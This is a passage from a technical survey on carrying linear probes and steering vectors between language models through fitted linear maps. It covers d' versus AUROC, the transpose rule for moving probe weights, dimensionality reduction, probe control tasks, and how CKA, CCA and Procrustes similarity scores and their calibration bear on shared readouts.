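where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the class means are 3 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, then $d'=3$ and AUROC is $\Phi(2.12)=0.983$. If the map adds an independent error along the probe, also with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance is 2. The standard deviation is then 1.41, so $d'$ falls to $3/1.41=2.12$ and AUROC falls to $\Phi(1.5)=0.933$. (A least-squares map would also shrink all of these scores, but multiplying them by a positive constant changes neither measure.) The probe keeps 71% of its $d'$ but 90% of its AUROC above chance, which falls from 0.483 to 0.433.

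The same error removes the same share of $d'$ wherever the probe starts, while the apparent loss in AUROC depends heavily on the starting point:

| $d'$ before | $d'$ after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 90% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 96% |

The loss that AUROC understates can matter a great deal in practice. With a threshold halfway between the class means, the probe misclassifies 6.7% of examples at $d'=3$ and 14.4% at $d'=2.12$. If a monitoring system can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of negative examples, the same drop in $d'$ reduces the share of positive examples it catches from 75% to 42%. AUROC also understates the loss for Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes, which kept 81 to 91% of above-chance AUROC but only 65 to 79% of $d'$.

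$d'$ is hard to estimate when AUROC is close to 1. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.90 and an AUROC of 0.99 to 3.29, so a handful of test examples can shift $d'$ noticeably, and a perfect AUROC makes it infinite. The conversion also assumes normal distributions with equal spread. Reporting both AUROC and $d'$ is best.

Neither measure depends on the threshold, so a readout can score well on both and still have a useless threshold. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and chose thresholds that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. This happened within the same model, so one should expect to need a new threshold after a map as well.

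### What a rotation costs

$d'$ also gives a simple estimate of how much a probe loses when its weights point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal size, and the weights are at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the class means. The spread is the same in every direction, but only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the means lies along the weights, so the probe keeps that fraction of $d'$. At 30° it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.983 only to 0.967.

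Tsatsos compared this estimate with real probes. He trained a probe on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, then applied it without a map to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. The direction between the mean safe and the mean unsafe prompt differed by 17° to 35° between each base model and these successors. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

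In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the $d'$ of the successor's own probe, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angle. This is probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so did not affect the score. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, and there are only four families, but it is consistent with the algebra. The angle between two models' concept directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

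No map was necessary because each successor began as a copy of its base model and still used nearly the same coordinates. Separately trained models do not share coordinates in this way. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.639 on two question-answering datasets when probes were moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have a width of 4,096. The average was 0.843 when the probes instead used coordinates defined by 300 anchor texts that both models had processed.

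### Two rules for carrying vectors between models

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but a map has to move them differently. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations of models A and B on one text. To use A's probe on B, replace $h_A$ with its prediction from $h_B$:

$$w_A^\top h_A\approx w_A^\top(M_{B\to A}h_B+b)=(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B+w_A^\top b .$$

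The carried probe therefore has weights $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$. The rule uses the transpose of the reverse map.

A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in A's activation. Applying the forward map before and after the change, and subtracting, gives

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta)+b'-(M_{A\to B}h_A+b')=M_{A\to B}\,\delta ,$$

where $b'$ is the forward map's constant vector. The steering vector moves forward through the map, and the constant cancels. Chen and colleagues use the same two rules, and Sadeghi and Becker derive them as above.

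A change of units shows why the rules differ. Suppose B stores the same two quantities as A, but the first is ten times as large and the second a tenth as large. An activation $(u,v)$ in A is then $(10u,\,v/10)$ in B. A probe with weights $(1,1)$ computes $u+v$ in A. The probe rule changes its weights to $(0.1,\,10)$, which still give $u+v$ in B. A steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(10,\,0.1)$, because the same change is larger in the first entry and smaller in the second. If we applied the steering rule to the probe, its weights would be $(10,\,0.1)$ and it would compute $100u+0.01v$, so $v$ would barely affect the result. The correct and incorrect weights are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02.

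When a map is orthogonal, the reverse map is its transpose, so the two rules give the same vector. The results differ when a map stretches some directions much more than others. When Sadeghi and Becker deliberately used the steering rule to transfer probes to Gemma-3-12B, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC.

Even within a single model, the best probe for a concept usually points in a different direction from the concept itself. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain this with two voxels, small volumes in a brain scan. The first voxel responds to the stimulus but is noisy. The second contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. A good linear classifier gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight, because subtracting it cancels noise in the first. A steering vector for the same concept would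 change only the first voxel.

The map must therefore predict more than the concept for a carried probe to work well. Suppose the first entry of A's activation has class means 3 apart and two independent sources of noise, one of spread 2 and one of spread 1. The second entry contains only the noise of spread 2. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes this shared noise and gives a $d'$ of 3. Now suppose the map from B predicts the first entry perfectly, including its noise, but always predicts the mean for the second. The carried probe then subtracts a constant, which removes no noise, so its spread is $\sqrt{5}$, its $d'$ is 1.34 and its AUROC is 0.83. The probe gets worse because the map lost the second entry, even though that entry contains no information about the concept by itself.

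Chen and colleagues compared refitted probes with probes carried over without retraining, using the same mapped activations. They mapped activations from the language model Pythia-160m into the smaller Pythia-70m, applied the smaller model's sparse autoencoder, and gave each probe between 1 and 50 of its features. Refitted probes almost matched probes built on the larger model's own autoencoder, averaged over eight classification datasets. Carried probes did much better than random features on most datasets but badly on two, about code and language. Refitting fixed both, so the mapped features still contained the relevant information, but the old weights no longer suited them. Transfer between two sizes of GPT-2 had problems with the same two kinds of data.

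A carried probe that works is better evidence that two models agree than a refitted probe that works, because the carried probe is trained without labels from the target. If a carried probe fails and a probe trained directly on the target also fails, the target doesn't encode the concept linearly at that layer. If only the direct probe works, the map has lost the information. If only the carried probe fails, the map has kept the information, but the carried weights are wrong for it.

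### Maps to a smaller width

A map to fewer dimensions must send some source directions to zero. A source probe's scores can be reproduced exactly after the map only if its weights have no component along those directions. If the weights do have such a component, its contribution to the score is lost. If the weights lie entirely along those directions, the mapped score is the same for every text.

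A typical probe loses less than this suggests. Suppose the class means are 3 apart along a randomly chosen direction, the spread within each class is 1 in all 2,304 source directions, and the map keeps 1,536 of those directions. On average, the map keeps two thirds of the squared distance between the means, so the $d'$ of a refitted probe falls from 3 to about $3\sqrt{2/3}=2.45$, which gives an AUROC of 0.958.

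A narrow model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly perpendicular. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Luisto (2025) notes in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* that language models seem to store concepts along such directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, a probe for one concept also picks up a little of the others.

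For random projections, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the distortion is small. In a standard version, any $n$ points have a linear map to $k$ dimensions that changes no squared distance between them by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3},$$

and a random matrix with slightly more outputs is very likely to be such a map. The original width does not appear in the formula. For 1,000 texts, a distortion of at most 20% requires about 1,600 dimensions, and one of at most 10% requires about 5,900. These are larger than the widths of many language models, and Luisto remarks that such results tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions.

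A random matrix that nearly preserves distances also nearly preserves a probe's scores if we multiply the probe's weights by the same matrix. For activations and weights of length one, the typical error in a score is about $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of output dimensions. With 1,536 dimensions, that is 0.026, and the largest error over 1,000 texts is usually below 0.1. A probe that separates two classes with every score at least 0.1 from the threshold would therefore usually still classify all the texts correctly, but a probe with scores closer to the threshold may misclassify some.

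Conditioning also affects how well the old weights work. In the example with 2,304 directions, a matrix of independent random numbers has a condition number of about 10. Multiplying the old weights by this matrix gives a $d'$ of only 1.90, against 2.45 for a refitted probe, because the matrix stretches some directions far more than others. If the matrix instead has perpendicular rows of equal length, its condition number is 1 and the old weights also reach 2.45.

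The lemma's guarantee does not extend to a map fitted to data. A random matrix is chosen independently of any particular probe, so it is extremely unlikely to remove exactly the direction the probe uses. A least-squares map, however, discards the source directions that do not help predict the target. If only the source model encodes some concept, the map may remove it completely while keeping nearly everything else.

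### What a working probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against concluding much more. A classifier could distinguish the retina's responses to one picture of a cat from its responses to one picture of a dog, even though the retina does not sort images by animal. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the classifier on animals that were not in its training data.

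A probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the concept. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. It was right every time, but each kind of question came from a different benchmark, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark was also right every time. After they removed whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. Part of that drop was inevitable because the benchmark and the reasoning label were the same variable. These data therefore cannot show whether the probe detected the kind of reasoning or the benchmark, and the model may still represent both.

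Testing whether the model also uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Sahoo and colleagues steered the model along the directions between the class means and recovered 40.0% accuracy, against 31.7% for random directions of the same length. The difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.286$), so they had no good evidence that the model relied on those directions.

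Features that merely correlate with the target concept are a particular problem for probes carried from one model to another. Researchers usually fit the map on general text, so it probably works best for broad features such as topic and style. If the positive and negative examples also differ in topic, the probe may transfer only because both models encode topic. Test sets in which the two classes have similar wording reduce this risk. For example, XSTest pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person.

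A classifier that uses only the text gives a baseline for how much the wording reveals. In Tsatsos's experiments, its AUROC on XSTest was 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, its AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful, so they evidently responded in part to alarming language.

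A control task measures how well a probe can do without the concept. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Hewitt and Liang with the idea of training a second probe of the same kind on randomised labels. The real probe's selectivity is its score minus the control probe's. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a clear example with small networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes with labels shuffled across sequences scored between 49.8 and 50.2%.

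A control must preserve the shortcut that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a direct answer will make the answer correct. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, drawn so that the overall success rate for the task and layer stays the same. Another tests whether the probe separates successes from failures at the same position. In that test, the real probes outscored the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out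 that a control probe can also score well by memorising individual words if the training and test sets share them. Memorising n-grams (short sequences of words) does not help the control probe if the two sets have none in common.

Some random baselines are much less demanding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) replaces the probe's weights with random directions and finds an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average has to be near 0.5 whatever the activations contain, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. Only the variation between random directions is informative, and it was small in those models. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) replaces the activations with random vectors of the same width. If a probe beat chance on new random vectors, the evaluation would be faulty, but this baseline can't show whether a probe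 relies on a correlate such as topic, because random vectors don't contain topic information either.

The right baseline for a map depends on the probe. For a refitted probe, the baseline is a random matrix of the same shape, with the probe trained the same way on its output, because a random matrix can preserve the source's information without being fitted to the target. For a carried probe, the baseline can be a map fitted on mismatched pairs, in which the source and target activations come from different texts. This map has the right shape and similar training data but captures no real correspondence between the models, so if a probe still works through it, the success must come from something other than that correspondence.

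## What similarity scores say about shared linear readouts

A carried probe tests a map on one concept. Similarity scores such as CKA and CCA instead compare two networks' activations as a whole, without labels. They measure how well the networks' linear readouts (weighted sums of an activation's entries, such as a probe's score) agree on average over a very large number of random tasks. A particular probe can carry over perfectly even when this average is near zero, or fail completely when it is near one.

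### CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance

Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ again be the centred activations of two networks on the same $M$ texts. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Up to a constant, $X^\top Y$ contains the covariance of every entry in one network with every entry in the other. CKA also equals the cosine between two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which list the dot products between all pairs of texts in each network. Both tables are $M$ by $M$, so the networks can have different widths. CKA stays the same if we shift, rotate or reflect either network's activations, or multiply them all by one constant. It changes if we stretch some directions more than others.

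CCA finds one readout in each network such that the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier readouts, until no directions remain. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, $\frac1N\sum_i\rho_i^2$, where $N$ is the smaller of the two widths. Any invertible linear transformation of either network leaves this score unchanged, even one that stretches a direction a thousandfold. A variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the activations.

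The Procrustes distance is the error that remains after the best rotation or reflection $R$:

$$d^2=\min_R\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. If the widths differ, one pads the narrower activations with zeros. Researchers usually divide each matrix by its overall length first, which puts $d^2$ between 0 and 2. The same changes of coordinates then leave CKA and the Procrustes distance unchanged.

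CKA, CCA and R² are all weighted sums of the same squared correlations. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its principal component $i$, $\mu_j$ the variance of $Y$ along its component $j$, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two components. For a least-squares map from $X$ to $Y$, scored on the texts used to fit it,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\lambda_i\mu_j r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\sum_j\mu_j^2}},\qquad R^2=\frac{\sum_{ij}\mu_j r_{ij}^2}{\sum_j\mu_j},\qquad \frac1N\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac1N\sum_{ij}r_{ij}^2 .$$

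CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variance in both networks, R² multiplies it by the variance in the target only, and CCA counts all directions equally.

### An average over random tasks

The link to readouts comes from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They assign a target number to every text and write the targets as a vector $z$. The best readout weights $w$ for network $X$ then maximise

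$$\frac1M z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G\,w,\qquad G=aC_X+bI,$$

where $C_X$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The first term measures how well the readout matches the targets. The second is a penalty, in which $a$ controls the cost of a readout with a large variance and $b$ the cost of large weights. The solution is $w^*=\frac1M G^{-1}X^\top z$. With $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$, this is ridge regression.

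The other network has its own best weights $v^*$ for the same targets. The agreement between the two networks is the dot product of their readouts over all texts,

$$\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=z^\top K_XK_Y\,z,\qquad K_X=\frac1M XG^{-1}X^\top ,$$

with $K_Y$ defined in the same way from $Y$. If the targets are random, with unit variance and no correlation between texts, the average agreement is the trace of $K_XK_Y$. Dividing by the average length of each network's own readouts gives a score between 0 and 1.

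The familiar similarity measures use different penalties. With $a=0$ the score is linear CKA, and with $a=1$ and $b=0$ it is the mean squared CCA correlation. Setting $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$, the ridge penalty, gives GULP, a distance whose square is the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts.

Unlike most trained probes, CKA's readouts have weights proportional to $X^\top z$. For two classes of equal size labelled $+1$ and $-1$, these weights are proportional to the difference between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker's probe formula gives the same weights when its penalty is very large. These readouts don't correct for correlated noise, and directions with a large variance dominate them. CCA uses ordinary least squares, which can use a direction even if it varies very little. All of these readouts are regressions, and Harvey and colleagues leave trained classifiers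 such as logistic regression to future work.

### Two networks that share one direction

Take two networks that each have two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 9 and one with variance 1. They share the small direction, which encodes a concept. The large direction is private, so its values in one network are unrelated to anything in the other. The covariance matrix between the networks then has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, while each network's own covariance matrix has the entries 9 and 1. CKA is

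$$\frac{1^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+1^2}}=\frac1{82}\approx0.01 .$$

A least-squares map between the networks predicts the concept entry exactly and always predicts the mean for the other entry. It explains 1 of 10 units of variance, so R² is 0.1 and the pooled cosine is 0.32. A probe for the concept uses only the low-variance concept entry, so the carried probe gives exactly the same scores as the original.

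If the networks instead share the large direction and each has a private concept in the small one, CKA rises to 81/82 and the cosine to 0.95, but a probe for either network's concept performs at chance when carried to the other network.

| | Shared concept, private large direction | Shared large direction, private concept |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| R² | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Pooled cosine | 0.32 | 0.95 |
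| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Squared GULP distance, $\lambda=1$ | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carried probe for the concept | perfect | chance |

Mean squared CCA correctly shows that the networks share one of their two directions, but not which one. The condition number doesn't identify the shared direction either, because each map has a single nonzero singular value, so its condition number is 1 whichever direction the networks share.

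CKA weights high-variance directions more heavily than R² does because it squares the variances. If the private direction had variance 99, R² would be 0.01 and CKA only 0.0001. For example, in the Qwen2.5 model of width 896 mentioned earlier, one direction holds at least 90% of the variance, and so at least 98.8% of the sum of squared variances. CKA between that model and another therefore depends almost entirely on whether the other model shares this direction.

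### Choosing the tasks

One can also measure agreement on a single task by computing $z^\top K_XK_Yz$ and dividing by the lengths of the two readouts. For the concept in the example, this gives 1 when the networks share it and 0 when they don't. Harvey and colleagues suggest this measure for testing a specific hypothesis, though it requires labels.

They also derive the best and worst cases over all targets of length one, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. Neither is very informative about a given probe. A high best case requires only one well-aligned task, and in the example that task is the concept or the large direction, whichever the networks share. The worst case can never be above zero because the activations are centred, so when every text has the same target, both readouts and their agreement are zero. A useful worst case would have to be restricted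 to tasks that people care about.

The average counts all tasks equally, and most of them are meaningless. Because the random targets are independent across texts, two nearly identical restaurant reviews are as likely to have opposite targets as equal ones. Real concepts usually give similar texts similar labels. The more general formula $\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$ allows for this by including a matrix $K_z$ of how strongly the targets of any two texts tend to agree. $K_z$ can be chosen to give more weight to tasks that vary smoothly across texts, or to a particular set of concepts. The standard scores set $K_z$ to the identity matrix.

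### Procrustes distance as a stricter test

Two networks with a small Procrustes distance must also have similar readouts on average, but the reverse can fail. Scale each network's total variance to 1, and let $D$ be the average squared distance between readouts with CKA's type of penalty. Harvey and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d^4}{\mathcal R}\le D\le\frac{4d^2-d^4}{\mathcal R},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the participation ratio of the difference $K_X-K_Y$. The participation ratio is the measure of effective dimension defined earlier, here computed from the absolute values of the eigenvalues. With this scaling it is at least 2, so $D$ must approach zero as $d$ does. A small $D$ forces $d$ to be small only if $\mathcal R$ is small too.

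Suppose each network has half of its variance in one shared direction and the other half spread evenly over 100 private directions. CKA is 0.99, because each private direction has only 0.005 of the variance and CKA squares it. The squared Procrustes distance is 1, halfway to its maximum, and R² is 0.5. Here $\mathcal R$ is 200 and $D$ is 0.005. For the two distances to be equivalent, the difference between the networks must have few effective dimensions. Low effective dimension in each network is not enough, since each has a participation ratio of only about 4 in this example.

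### Chance levels

Even unrelated activations have a positive CKA, and it can be large when there are few texts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average over all random pairings of the texts as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{M-1},$$

where $\mathrm{PR}_X$ and $\mathrm{PR}_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two sets of activations. With 1,024 texts and a ratio of 100 in both networks, the chance level is 0.10. With a ratio of 10, it is 0.01.

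CKA between two unrelated networks is much higher when their activations are purely random. If the width is eight times the number of texts, each network's participation ratio is about 8/9 of the number of texts, and CKA is about 0.89. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it differs between layers and models. CCA rescales all directions to the same variance, which makes the participation ratio equal to the width. Two unrelated networks of width 768 therefore have a mean squared CCA of about 0.75 on 1,024 texts.

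Much of CKA's bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Each diagonal entry compares a text with itself, so it is positive in both networks however unrelated they are. The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the resulting tables and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

$$\frac{1}{M(M-3)}\left[\operatorname{Tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(M-1)(M-2)}-\frac{2}{M-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

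and treats the two factors of the denominator the same way. The last two terms do the work of centring. Under random pairing, debiased CKA averages exactly zero and typically strays from it by $\sqrt{2/(M(M-3))}$, which is 0.0014 for 1,024 texts. It can be slightly negative.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same correction to estimate CKA from small batches when a dataset's activations don't fit in memory. Without the correction, the bias would remain no matter how many batches were averaged.

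Debiasing doesn't remove ordinary sampling error. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, but a version that depends mainly on pairs of very similar images needed 30,000.

Permutation can calibrate any similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one network's activations many times, recompute the score each time, and use a high percentile of these scores, usually the 95th, as a threshold $\tau$. For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22.

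Neither correction changes which tasks the score averages over. With many texts, the thresholds in the two-direction example are close to zero, so CKA stays near 0.01 when the probe works and near 0.99 when it fails.

### How much convergence survives calibration

Calibration has mattered most in the debate about whether large models come to represent the world alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that even vision models and language models become more similar as they grow. Wider models have a higher chance level for CKA if their activations also have a higher effective dimension. Depth also raises the chance level when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers to compare, while two 12-layer models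 have 144.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. To calibrate the scores, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recomputed the maximum over all layers each time, so that the threshold accounted for the search over layers. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. Scores based on shared nearest neighbours barely changed. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges. However, the calibrated CKA correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero.

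Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration may have removed the trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to depend on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. For example, if a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model with a maximum of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.19. The larger model scores lower because one of its layers has a high effective dimension, even if the 0.35 came from another layer.

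They compared four families of language models with 17 vision models and measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA. For debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer, calibration changed the correlation by at most 0.06. Calibrated CKA also kept the direction of its trend in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model.

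This reopens the question but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. At the middle layer, the correlation for BLOOMZ was 0.70 when they clipped extreme values before scaling each activation to length one, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −1.00 when they only scaled.

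*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour scores depend only on which inputs are closest, while CKA depends on how large the distances are. Two models could therefore rank all distances identically and still have a low CKA, if one of them compressed the long distances. Shi and colleagues looked for this in 136 pairs of vision and language models. Allowing any increasing curve between the two models' distances, instead of a straight line, typically explained about a thousandth of the discrepancy or less. The models evidently differ in how they rank the distances, too.

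### Tests against what networks can do

A similarity score should change when a network loses information that matters, and stay about the same when nothing important has changed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested both requirements on BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional representations. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a sentiment probe on what was left. For comparison, they measured the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

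CKA exceeded this yardstick only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance exceeded its yardstick at about 85% deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. CKA responds late because of the weights in its formula. In the two-direction example, completely deleting the concept from a network leaves a CKA of 0.994 between the original and the damaged version.

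PWCCA failed the opposite test because its distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights was larger than its distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10. Ding and colleagues compared the measures on 30,480 examples, and the Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of examples, no measure predicted better than chance how accurate models would be on unfamiliar data.

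In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues added that CKA can change greatly under simple transformations that leave classes linearly separable. For instance, suppose a network's activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and we make a copy in which the activations for a random half of the texts are shifted by 20 units along one direction. Every probe that uses only the other 99 directions works exactly as before, but the CKA between the original and the copy is 0.10.

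A similar mismatch can arise in training. If a network computes its output as $Wh$ from an activation $h$, then for any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Without a penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs at each sample size reached a CKA of 0.99, nor did any of 500 pairs trained in the infinite-data limit. Yet with 4,096 or more training examples, the two networks in a pair reliably matched in their set of all possible linear readouts, which is what CCA compares.

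With a penalty on the weights, CKA was also reliably above 0.99. The penalty made the encoders much better conditioned, lowering the median condition number of $EE^\top$, where $E$ is the compressing matrix, from 4.66 to 1.03. Several of the paper's predictions failed in image classifiers, so the size of this effect in ordinary networks is uncertain.

Later benchmarks have broadened these tests. *ReSi* (2024) compares similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions. It also builds groups of models that should be similar within each group and different between groups, then tests whether the scores reflect that grouping.

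### What a small mapping error guarantees

The error of a linear map can guarantee something that an average over tasks cannot. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) considers two encoders, $h$ and $g$, which turn texts into vectors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error, over all texts, of the best map from $g$ to $h$. A classifier with weight matrix $E$ multiplies $h$ by $E$, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities with the softmax function. If we feed it the mapped vectors from $g$, its scores change by at most $\lVert E\rVert\varepsilon$, where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the most that $E$ can stretch a vector. Softmax magnifies a change by at most some constant $c$, so

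$$\lVert p_h(x)-p_g(x)\rVert\le c\,\lVert E\rVert\,\varepsilon$$

for every text $x$, where $p_h$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities from the original and the mapped vectors. With two classes, a weight vector of length 2 and a largest error of 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.2 and the probability by at most 0.05. The classifier on $g$ is a carried probe.

The bound is very cautious because it covers every linear classifier, including the one that relies on the worst-predicted direction. When the two example networks share only the concept, the map's error in the private direction is large, so the bound allows a complete failure even though the probe carries over perfectly. The bound also depends on the single worst text, whereas R² averages over texts, so a high R² doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$.

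The paper's experiments used 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. For each pair of models, the experiments measured how closely a classifier on one model could reproduce the probabilities of a sentiment classifier on the other. The linear correlation between the remaining difference in probabilities and the similarity measure was 0.94 for the Procrustes distance, 0.97 for PWCCA and 0.23 for CKA, but the rank correlations were all between 0.02 and 0.17. A few unusual pairs probably account for much of the linear correlation, so these results are weak evidence that PWCCA or the Procrustes distance can rank ordinary pairs.

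How well a linear map fits also depends on its direction. Some of the encoders were easier to map to than others, almost regardless of the source. CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance are symmetric, so they cannot show this difference. In the earlier example, the map from $(u,v)$ to $u$ has an R² of 1. If $u$ and $v$ have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the best linear map from $u$ to $(u,v)$ has an R² of only 0.5, while CKA is 0.71 in both directions.

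## Three language model families: poorly predicted activations, working probes

A bound that covers every linear classifier must hold for the worst one. Sadeghi and Becker instead measured how well particular probes and steering vectors work after a map carries them between LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, three instruction-tuned models from different families. On texts about the concepts being probed and steered, the maps explained less than half of the variance in the target model's activations, and in one case only 13%. The probes still worked well after the transfer, but the steering vectors usually lost more of their effectiveness.

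### The design

Sadeghi and Becker made twelve comparisons, testing two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on each of the six ordered pairs of the three models. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the probes and steering vectors on half of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They took activations from the last token of each text, at layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They fitted the maps on the 12,800 Wikipedia texts described earlier, so the concept labels did not influence the fit.

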